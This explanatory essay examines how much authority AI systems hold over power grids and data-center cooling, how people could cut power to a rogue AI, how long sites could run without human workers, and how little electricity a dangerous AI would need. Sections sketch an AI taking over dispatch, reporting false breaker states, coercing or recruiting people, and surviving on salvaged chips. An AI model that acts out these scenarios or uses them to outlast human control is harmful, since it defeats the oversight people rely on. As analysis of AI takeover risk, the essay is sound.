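Human operators can overrule the dispatch program by holding a plant at a fixed output, taking a line out of service or ordering blackouts, as ERCOT's operators did in February 2021. They can't overrule a relay in time, because it acts before anyone can read the alarm.

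The dispatch program sets how much power the plants produce and mostly takes demand as given. An AI system in charge of it could leave a region short of power, but it couldn't supply a site whose incoming breakers were open.

### What grid operators use AI for

An AI system can have four levels of authority over equipment:

- **Advice:** people read what it recommends, then decide and act themselves.
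- **Action with approval:** it prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees.
- **Action with human veto:** it acts by itself unless somebody stops it.
- **Action without a human:** nobody is watching, or it acts too fast for anybody to intervene.

Most AI tools at American grid operators give advice, often about planning. PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's sister company Tapestry, to check applications from power plants that want to join the grid. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ reads applications of up to 6,000 pages and flags errors in minutes, a job that normally takes weeks. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says the operator will evaluate the tool's impact during this first round of applications. HyperQ cannot operate breakers, but a mistake by the tool could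 delay a power plant.

ERCOT's tools are closer to daily operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two that forecast, from two hours to a week ahead, how much energy the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible users will draw. ERCOT says language models might one day recommend emergency actions such as blackouts, but it lists several problems, including missing safety guardrails and a poor grasp of physics. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026), an article about planning new grid connections, reports that ERCOT was also working on machine learning with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by December 2026.

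In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them for grid operations. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that operators check only a handful of the billions of possible scenarios for the coming days. His models could make some studies up to a thousand times faster. If operators come to rely on these studies, they can still reject the advice, but they may have no quick way to check it.

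Some Chinese grid companies have given AI more authority. At State Grid's company in Jiaxing, an assistant called Qihang detects faults, makes phone calls and prepares work orders at one click. China Daily (2025) describes a human dispatcher using it to handle a fault, so it seems to give advice and also act when a person approves.

State Grid's pilot in Xinchang County, in the same province, goes further. On June 12, 2026, strong sunshine produced more solar power than the local grid could use, and the surplus began to flow back toward the main grid. An AI agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five power lines operated, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The agent learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Xinhua calls the response instant and doesn't mention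 a dispatcher approving it, so dispatchers probably have at most a veto over the agent's actions.

The Xinchang example covers one county and lines of 35 kilovolts or less, far below the voltages that supply a gigawatt campus. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on coordinating small power sources, told Eco-Business in *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?* that a grid that puts reliability first can't make full use of AI for dispatch, and that AI mostly assists with decisions. Chinese law also doesn't settle who is responsible when an AI tool makes a mistake. But the same article reports that Shenzhen used AI more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025 to reduce demand at peak hours, so some of these systems already help decide who uses less power.

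### Power plants without operators on site

Remote operation of power plants also predates modern AI. Utilities have run small hydroelectric plants from distant control rooms for decades, and they can start many gas turbines that cover peak demand without anyone on site. A remote operator can still stop these plants, but only through the software and the communications link. Someone who needs to close a valve by hand may have to travel a long way to the plant first.

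The distances can be much greater in oil and gas. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck?* describes Yggdrasil, a group of Norwegian fields more than 150 kilometers offshore that Aker BP will run from a control room in Stavanger. A mistake in starting or stopping such a site can mean losing a week of production or flying technicians out by helicopter. The article recommends that human operators keep final authority over industrial AI, but at a site like this they would use that authority almost entirely through a screen.

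Nuclear operators have been more cautious. At Diablo Canyon in California, an AI tool called Neutron Enterprise helps staff search the plant's technical documents but doesn't operate the reactor. The automatic systems that can shut a reactor down are conventional, and regulators have examined them for decades. Software would have a larger role in a remotely run microreactor, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed remote operation.

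### Data center cooling

Data center operators have given AI direct control of cooling for longer than most utilities have used it in grid operations. The DeepMind system that cut Google's cooling energy by 40 percent in 2016 only recommended settings, which staff then applied. Its neural networks, trained on past readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different pump speeds and temperature settings would affect energy use.

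The staff found this too much work, so in 2018 Google let the system act. Every five minutes, it took readings from the site, compared possible actions and sent its choice to the local control system. The savings were about 12 percent at first and about 30 percent after nine months, as the system gathered more data. (The 2016 figure isn't directly comparable, since it came from a different test.)

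Google limited what the system could do. The system discarded any action whose outcome it couldn't predict confidently. The local controls, a simpler program that people understood, then checked the remaining actions against safety limits set by the site's operators and blocked any that broke one. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time and return control to ordinary automatic rules.

Other companies have built similar controllers. Meta reported in 2024 that a learned controller had cut cooling fan energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent in a pilot region. Phaidra, whose founders include former DeepMind engineers, sells AI cooling control to data center operators.

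Cooling software gives people one more way to stop the chips, though it can't keep them running without electricity. If the coolant pumps stop, the chips overheat within minutes and their protective circuits slow them down or switch them off.

The equipment that switches a site to backup power acts without a human and doesn't need AI. Mughees and colleagues note that ERCOT counted 26 occasions between January 2023 and September 2025 when more than 100 MW of large computing load dropped off after a voltage disturbance.

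| Level of authority | Older automation | AI systems by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Demand forecasts | ERCOT's forecasting tools, HyperQ, the Diablo Canyon search tool |
| Action with approval | Switching plans that a computer prepares for an operator | Parts of Qihang |
| Action with human veto | Five-minute dispatch, frequency control | Google's cooling control, probably the Xinchang agent |
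| Action without a human | Protective relays, transfer to backup power | None of the systems above |

The automation that operates with the least human involvement is mostly old and simple. A relay, for example, compares a measurement with a fixed setting, so engineers can test it and predict what it will do. It can take major actions, but it has no goals. Replacing it with a learned system would add little speed and lose that predictability.

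### How well language models handle grid tasks

Researchers have mostly tested language models on simulated grids or invented data, and the models' scores depend heavily on the task. *PowerDAG* (2026) tested an agent, a model that uses software tools over several steps, on 150 questions about local distribution grids. Before each step, the system checked that the agent had done the necessary groundwork. The agent answered 98 percent of the questions correctly on the first attempt with GPT-5.5 and almost 93 percent with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that a utility could run on its own computers.

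This is impressive for an engineer's assistant but not good enough for a controller. A program that sets plant output every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so a 2 percent error rate would produce nearly six bad instructions a day, though ordinary software could probably catch some of them.

Repairing a faulty grid is much harder than answering questions about one. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) tested an agent on fixing problems in simulated grids. The agent succeeded in 61.5 percent of cases on a grid with 14 nodes, 46.2 percent with 30 nodes and 23.1 percent with 57. On the 57-node grid, 162 of 321 violations remained, although the agent called its tools more than three times as often as on the 14-node grid. A limit on how many rounds it could take was partly responsible. The percentages also match 8, 6 and 3 successes in 13 attempts, so the samples may be very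 small. Still, success fell as the grids grew, and the models that real grid operators use have thousands of nodes.

*RestoreBench* (2026) tested AI models on a simulated 118-node grid, using 46 cases in which the standard calculation of voltages and power flows fails to reach an answer. The models had to change the grid so that the calculation worked again. Agents generally did better than a plain chatbot but took longer. Some attempts failed because the model proposed an invalid action, put its answer in the wrong format or ran out of time.

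In *PowerBench* (2026), models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when they had to compare several. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so finding the right data isn't necessarily the hard part.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 kinds of task, found that when every agent fails a task, the task or its scoring is often defective. It also found that cheaper and open models still made substantial errors. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) use a hidden program to recompute the physics, so an agent can't score well just by writing a convincing report.

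Models are improving quickly, and the best ones of late 2026 would probably beat many of these results. But controllers that are good individually can still cause problems together. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which a growing share of a grid's operators used AI. The grid's overall performance began to decline because the operators with AI made unexpected moves and the others struggled to respond. An AI system that had taken over only part of a grid might face the same problem with the people running the rest.

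### What control of the software gives

When an operator opens a breaker from a control room, the command passes through the control center's computers and a communications link to a controller in the substation. Software anywhere along this path can block or delay the command, or report that the breaker is open when it isn't.

False information may be the bigger danger, because people who think everything is normal won't send anyone to check. Before the blackout of August 2003, an ordinary bug stopped the alarm software at an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour the operators didn't realize how much trouble their grid was in. According to ERCOT's paper, most odd prices in its market came from bad data fed into the dispatch program, and some of these problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

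A person at the equipment can operate it without the network. High-voltage breakers generally have a mechanical trip that works by hand, and many gas valves have a handwheel. After opening the breaker, a crew can switch it to local control and lock it so that no remote command closes it. Software can't undo this, but it might start backup generators or feed the site through another line, so the crew has to know every line into the site. The crew also has to know which switches can't safely interrupt a heavy current, because opening one under load can cause an electric arc that kills the person doing it.

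Disconnecting one site by hand is also far easier than running a grid by hand. ERCOT handles about 1,250 generating units. If an operator phoned each one with a new instruction, at one minute per call, a single round would take almost 21 hours, compared with five minutes for the software. Operators would instead leave most plants at a steady output and adjust a few large ones, which would be expensive and less reliable but might keep the power on. So people could quickly stop a data center whose AI had taken over dispatch, but they might then struggle for a few weeks to run the rest of the grid.

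The obvious precaution is to limit what an AI system may do. A forecasting tool needs to read grid data but doesn't need permission to send commands. Utilities generally separate their control systems from office networks and the internet, and NERC's security rules make it hard for ERCOT to use cloud computing for critical work. ERCOT lists this as a barrier to adopting machine learning, but the rules also make it harder for an AI system in an outside data center to reach grid controls. Changing them to make AI more convenient would weaken that protection.

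### Whether people are keeping the skill

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI use every six months, with the first reports due in 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) reports that the regulators warned of a "growing dependency". In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review, which would cover each system's level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

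These reviews could show where AI has authority and who supervises it, and there may be little supervision. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Even with a complete list of AI systems, regulators wouldn't know whether a crew could run the equipment without AI.

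POWER Magazine's article on remote operation says that operators are retiring faster than companies can pass on what they know, and it presents AI as part of the answer. That may well work day to day, but new staff who learn the job with an AI system may never practice doing it alone. ERCOT still has the opposite problem, because it has always hired for experience with power systems and few of its staff are ready to develop machine learning tools. They could probably run the grid without AI, but they would probably be less able to notice when an AI tool is wrong.

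Workers have already restored a grid manually after attackers took control of its software. In December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within hours, although the control centers took months to recover fully. The crews knew the substations, and the equipment still worked without the computers.

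North American standards require some preparation for this. Grid control room operators must be certified, and grid operators need a backup plan that takes effect within two hours if they lose their main control center. NERC requires at least two hours of training every two years for field crews who have unusual switching tasks in a restart after a blackout. That requirement doesn't cover data centers, so their staff, who are the most likely to be near the right breaker, may have had even less practice.

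## How long power would last without human workers

If every worker in the world stopped working tomorrow, but the machines stayed undamaged and the AI systems kept running, the public grid would probably fail within about a day. Ordinary data centers would then run on diesel for a day or two before losing power. A few sites with their own power supply might last for years.

Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run without human workers. Some limits, such as how much fuel a plant keeps, are well documented, but estimates of how long the equipment would run unattended are mostly engineers' guesses.

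### How long each kind of plant would run

The most detailed guesses come from The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, where a reader asked how long the power would stay on if most people turned into zombies. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, an engineer on the column's staff, goes through the main types of power plant and expects nearly all of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours. The answer is undated but discusses the blackout of August 2003, so it may describe plants that were less automated than today's.

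The table uses Una's estimates for coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants. The ones for wind and solar are rougher.

| Source | Fuel or service limit | Estimated time with nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | About four months of coal in the yard, but 8–24 hours' worth in the bunkers that feed the burners | 12–18 hours |
| Gas | Almost no fuel on site | 1–3 days, until the pipeline loses pressure |
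| Nuclear | 18–24 months between refuelings | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Weeks or months of water behind the dam | Days or weeks |
| Wind | No fuel, but service visits about once or twice a year | Weeks or months for one turbine, if the grid stays up |
| Solar with batteries | No fuel | Possibly years at an off-grid site |

Coal plants would stop first, although they have plenty of fuel. The *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, puts their stocks in August 2026 at 119 to 125 days' worth, depending on the type of coal. But at most plants, people use bulldozers to push the coal from the pile onto a conveyor. Una adds that a critical alarm requiring an operator's response goes off at a coal plant every one to three hours on average.

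Gas turbines need less attention. Una once worked at a plant that ran for three days at a time while operators did little except lower the output at night and raise it in the morning. The nuclear estimate is weaker because it comes from two plant operators.

An AI system that controlled the grid's software could keep the power on longer than an empty control room would. It could respond to alarms, cut off customers and split the grid into smaller sections, much as human operators do in Una's second scenario, where the zombies arrive gradually. Fuel and wear would then limit how long the power lasted. A reactor might run for a year or more, and a hydroelectric plant might run until an essential part failed. A coal plant would still need people to push coal onto its conveyor, unless the AI also controlled the bulldozers.

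Breakdowns would accumulate too. Utility Dive, a news site for the power industry, reports that the forced outage rate for conventional plants in North America rose to 9.2 percent in 2025. As Power Magazine explains, this measures the share of time lost to unplanned failures, weighted by plant size and including partial losses. Crews are constantly ending these outages. If the average outage lasts three days (an assumed figure), the average run between outages is about

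$$3\ \text{days} \times \frac{1 - 0.092}{0.092} \approx 30\ \text{days}.$$

Without repairs, each plant would shut down permanently at its next serious failure. If failures came at random, half of the plants would be shut down within three weeks and about 95 percent within three months, even with perfect software and unlimited fuel. Coal plants would do worse, because their outage rate reached 14.1 percent in 2025 (Montalbano, *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*).

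### Why the grid would fail first

A reactor with a year's fuel is little use to a distant data center if the grid between them has collapsed. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, shows how quickly a grid can collapse. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, 355 MW of generation disconnected around Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 MW followed 19 seconds later, and 928 MW a second after that. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the loss around Granada.

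The problem was high voltage. As the voltage rose, protective equipment disconnected generators, including some that had been helping to hold it down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the technical rules. The grid's automatic defenses then cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. It couldn't stop this cascade because it reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

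Spanish operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that they switched by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the capacity was connected, and they couldn't connect the rest in time.

If everyone stopped work, factories and offices would soon draw much less power. Many lines would then be lightly loaded, and voltages could rise in a similar way. Faster automatic controls would help, and ENTSO-E says the solutions are already technically feasible. But an unattended grid would also have too little generation in some places, too much in others, and unrepaired lines. Data centers could add to the imbalance. Utility Dive reports that data centers in the eastern grid cut their demand by 1.8 GW after a single transmission fault in February 2025.

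Restarting a grid takes even more people. After the blackout in Portugal and Spain, it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) by ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators. If every grid had failed, no neighboring grid could supply the power to begin restarting. During the 2003 blackout, a section of western New York kept nearly 6,000 MW running and later helped restart the rest, but Una says that operators had to isolate it first. Without repair crews, a line that came down in a storm would stay down.

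### Sites that might outlast it

A site that can power itself while disconnected from the grid could keep running after the grid collapses. A gas plant would add only a few days unless the site has a big fuel tank, because the pipeline would lose pressure. A hydroelectric plant beside a data center would probably last much longer, provided that it can start and regulate itself without the grid.

An "unattended" hydroelectric plant usually still has somebody on call. *Advanced Technology for the Control of an Unattended, Hydro Power Plant* (Dy Liacco, Mowrey and Villena, 1983) treats the basic problem as getting human help only when the plant definitely needs it. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* describes a plan that would leave no operators in a group of plants and cut operating costs by 36 percent. Twelve people would still work at a control center, and maintenance workers would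 learn to operate the plants locally.

An incident at a French dam, recorded in the accident database ARIA, gives an idea of what those people do. The dam lost its outside power supply at half past midnight, and its generator stopped automatically. The sensors that tracked the position of the central valve had no backup power, so the controller could no longer regulate the water level. Workers had also locked the lift gates shut for maintenance. By the time an operator arrived, about half an hour later, the water was 15 cm above the maximum level. The dam had a backup system for opening the valves, so it might have been all right with nobody there, but an AI system relying on that backup would run the risk that the last crew had left something locked or switched off.

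Solar panels and batteries are probably the best choice for a small site. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) suggests that an automated microgrid with renewable power could run for days, weeks or possibly years, but the article is promoting microgrids and gives no failure rates. An off-grid 100 MW solar site could still supply 84 MW after five years without repairs, based on assumed failure rates. A coolant leak could stop the chips long before that, and the chips would eventually wear out.

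### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, which is far more than staying powered for a few years. They would need chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to maintain that industry.

At first, the AI systems could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Cotra also expects them to need new science as materials run short or pollution from their own factories causes problems.

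Cotra's milestone depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run robots that repair a power plant while human crews still do the work. If everyone died at that point, the AI might lose power before it could build the robots. Cotra thinks the gap between capability and deployment would be short because AI companies and their suppliers would rush to automate. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

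She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. She also accepts that a takeover could come first, while AI systems still depend on people for important physical work.

### Cotra against Lee

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, author of the newsletter Understanding AI, in a 2026 conversation published by Asterisk. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

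Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their AI, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make the robot bodies that factories already produce much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands sense touch and control force far better than robot hands, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

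His strongest point is about repair. If a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week, nobody will buy it for ordinary work. An AI system that only wanted to survive could ignore the price, but it couldn't ignore the labor. Let $L$ be the hours a robot works before it is beyond repair, and let $c$ be the hours of robot labor needed to build and maintain it, including its share of the work in mines, factories and power plants. Without people, the robot population can sustain itself only if

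$$L > c.$$

A robot that lasts one week supplies at most 168 hours of work. Smarter software could lower $c$ by organizing the work better, and sturdier parts would raise $L$. Cotra's concern with software and Lee's concern with hardware therefore both matter.

Lee illustrates the importance of tacit skill, meaning know-how that nobody has written down, by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists in Taiwan who know which settings each machine needs would be gone. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee agrees that people will try to automate these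 jobs but isn't sure the savings would be large.

The supply chain is the hardest part to automate bit by bit. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with a person on hand for the rest. Those people would have to be spread around the world, including at a mine in Chile if it supplies something essential. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the odd jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

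Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She wants researchers to map the work these people do in detail and track the number as it falls. Once it reaches the thousands or hundreds, an AI system might manage with a few people it had coerced or recruited. Lee doubts that the number will get that low without very capable robots. He thinks that a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, an AI could run a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. It would still need tens of millions of them, and he hopes they would refuse.

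Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligent AI could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the technology could take decades. Nobody has good evidence either way, which makes confident forecasts difficult.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The number of workers could fall a long way before it reached zero. In Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra defines three stages by what would happen to output if people, or the AI systems, were suddenly gone:

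- **Adequacy:** without people, output falls drastically but no longer to zero.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise without people, because they only get in the way.

Agriculture hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters make farmers far more productive but would stand idle if nobody could do farm work. Computer chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a modern program.

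Cotra applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and might already have reached it. Production would reach adequacy later, because AI systems would first have to learn a wide range of physical skills and factories would have to build enough robots.

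Adequacy in production is the most important of the three for the dependence on upkeep. Until an AI system reaches it, losing all its human workers would eventually shut the system down. After that, it could survive losing them in a conflict, although the loss might still set it back by decades.

### Robots in power work

Robots already do some jobs at power plants and on power lines, but nearly all of these jobs are narrow. Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot can walk a set route through a plant, take thermal images, read gauges and return to a charging dock. National Grid has used one in Massachusetts to inspect a converter station while the high voltage was on. People choose the route, judge the findings and make the repairs.

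Solar installation machines spare workers heavy lifting. Maximo, which the American power company AES introduced in 2024, lifts panels into place on their frames, but a crew still has to prepare the ground, supply the machine with panels and do the wiring.

Hydro-Québec developed LineScout, a robot that crawls along live high-voltage lines, gets past obstacles and can tighten loose bolts. A person controls it remotely. In China, State Grid uses robots on lower-voltage lines to strip insulation and clamp on new wires. A crew brings the robot on a truck, raises it to the line and supervises the work.

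Humanoid robots are mostly still in trials. In late 2025, the French nuclear company Orano began testing a humanoid called Hoxo at a training school in southern France. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) write that most current humanoids can't do much useful work, and that companies buy them mainly for research or marketing. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids and 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from such a small base that the trend may not mean much.

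Denain and Rivière also ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest component limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, which is currently enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A few million robots by early 2031 would fit Cotra's shorter timeline better than Lee's, but only if the robots were good enough to replace skilled workers.

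Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 40,000 human construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Their estimate doesn't account for robots building other robots, which could reduce those numbers later.

### Replacing a transformer

Even a site with good maintenance robots would need spare parts, and large power transformers are among the hardest to make. One can weigh several hundred tons, and in 2024 American buyers faced waits of roughly one and a half to four years. The United States imports most of its large transformers and has only one domestic producer of the special steel for their cores.

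Much of the work of building a large power transformer is still manual. Workers guide paper-wrapped copper conductors into coils, a skill that takes years to master, and stack the core from thin sheets of steel. They dry the assembly under vacuum to remove moisture from the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test it at high voltage. Then a specialist crew has to move the transformer, often on a railcar built for the purpose.

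Repairs are often slow even when people are available to do them. Qualitrol, which sells equipment for monitoring transformers, writes that NERC looked into prolonged outages at power plants and found supply problems, too few staff, inexperienced project managers and difficulty finding the specifications for parts. An AI system with perfect records would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need to obtain replacement parts.

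An existing transformer, however, can work for decades. If 1 percent of them failed each year, a site with one transformer would have a 95 percent chance of keeping it for five years:

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95.$$

A spare would improve those odds, and a small solar site might not need a large transformer. The AI system could therefore go a few years without the copper mines, steel mills and paper mills that supply materials for new transformers, and without the people who know how to wind them.

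Much of the dispute about how long AI will need people confuses keeping a small site running for a few years with reproducing the industry that built it. Steven Byrnes's AI with a solar panel and two robots only has to keep its site running at the start, and it can take panels and chips from abandoned buildings. Lee's long forecast is mostly about reproducing the industry. A surviving site would have to do that before its equipment and whatever it could salvage wore out. AI Impacts expects chips to last five to seven years. If Lee is right that even human engineers might need decades to restart the chip industry with all its machines intact, an AI system would have to learn several times faster than they could, or start with a very large stock of spare chips.

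## How little power a dangerous AI system could need

A small solar site might run for years without people, but its power supply limits how much AI it can run. Whether that limit makes the site harmless depends on how much electricity a dangerous system needs. Discussions often confuse the power needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), the power needed to run one copy of it, and the power needed to run enough copies to be dangerous.

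### Training a model, running a copy and running many

Training takes a lot of power at once. *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's database of models, puts the largest training run as of August 2026 at more than 100 MW. The true figure may well be higher, because the chart includes only runs that Epoch AI could estimate, and the biggest sites can now supply about a gigawatt. But anyone who obtains a trained model's files can skip the training.

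Running a trained model takes far less power than training it. A common type of AI server has eight accelerators and draws about 10 kW. With Nvidia's H200 chips, it has 1,128 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory. Some of the largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 500 GB, so one server can hold the whole model.

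Many copies can share that one set of parameters, if a copy means one agent working on its own task. Each copy then needs separate memory only for the text it has read and written so far. In models that store this compactly, 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) take up about 7 GB. So a server can run roughly

$$\frac{1{,}128\ \text{GB} - 500\ \text{GB}}{7\ \text{GB per copy}} \approx 90\ \text{copies}, \qquad \text{at}\ \frac{10\ \text{kW}}{90} \approx 110\ \text{W each}.$$

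This is an estimate from memory sizes, and the real number could easily be half or double, since the copies slow each other down. The 110 W is an average that applies only when the server is full. Running a single copy of this model at full speed takes the whole server, which needs about 10 kW.

How much power it takes to run enough copies to matter depends on what they are supposed to do. A 1 GW site has 100,000 times the power of one server:

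$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{10\ \text{kW per server}} = 100{,}000\ \text{servers}.$$

This leaves out cooling and other overhead, so it is a little high. Epoch AI rates New Carlisle, which has about 1.1 GW of power, as equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100 chips, enough to fill 87,500 eight-chip servers. The table uses the simpler number and assumes 90 copies per server. The comparisons with buildings are rough.

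| Copies at once | Servers | Power | A similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 10 kW | Eight American homes, or a small restaurant |
| 2,000 | 22 | 220 kW | A large supermarket |
| 200,000 | 2,200 | 22 MW | A town with 18,000 homes |
| 9 million | 100,000 | 1 GW | Somewhat more than San Diego |
| 300 million | 3.3 million | 33 GW | Every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 |

The figure of 200,000 copies matches Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the figure of 300 million comes from Karnofsky. But the small rogue trading firm he describes might need no more electricity than a supermarket, if a model of this size were capable enough.

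### Where the savings come from

Each of these loads is shrinking for a given level of capability, partly because chips are becoming more energy efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year, or about 5.4-fold over five years.

Lower numerical precision also saves energy, because the chips move less data. Storing a parameter in four bits instead of 16 cuts the memory it needs by three-quarters, usually with a small loss of accuracy. According to *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion parameters, fits into the 128 GB of memory on an Apple M4 Max, a chip sold in desktop computers. Epoch AI gives that model a score of about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and gives the original GPT-4 of March 2023 about 126.

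Better algorithms get more out of each calculation. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion.

Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training computation. That 3 percent doesn't include training the larger model. So distillation greatly reduces the computation needed to reproduce a capability that a large model already has, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone could have reached that capability first with little computation.

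### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a developer needs each year to train a model to the same level, and their estimates differ enormously. The term "algorithmic progress" is a bit misleading, since much of the gain probably comes from better training data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computation needed falls by about two thirds each year.

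Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* like this:

$$C = k \log F + b.$$

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by

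$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6\ \text{times a year}.$$

The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because *k* is so uncertain. The value from LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and the value from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. For each level of capability, its author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less computation than any model before them. The median of these lines gives 16 times a year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60. The author's overall guess for the following year is 20 times, with a range of 2 to 200. A commenter on the full post found it believable that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16 to 26 times a year, but thought this overestimated the underlying progress.

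In Epoch AI's table, the reduction in training computation depends heavily on which models are compared. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 86 times less training computation. It scored slightly lower than OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, with only 11 times less. Epoch AI marks its computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

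Suppose that a training run needs 100 MW today, and that its length and the hardware stay the same. If the computation falls by a factor of *r* each year, the power needed after five years is

$$\frac{100\ \text{MW}}{r^5}.$$

| Yearly reduction | Basis | Power needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 0.4 MW |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 13 kW |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 95 W |
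| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.13 W |

At 3 times a year, the run would need a room full of servers, and at 6 times, little more than one server. The last row's result is absurd, since 0.13 W wouldn't power a small light bulb. MIRI's author measured the rate of 60 times over two recent years and doesn't claim it will continue for five more. The rate of 6 times may not continue either, even though its result looks more reasonable.

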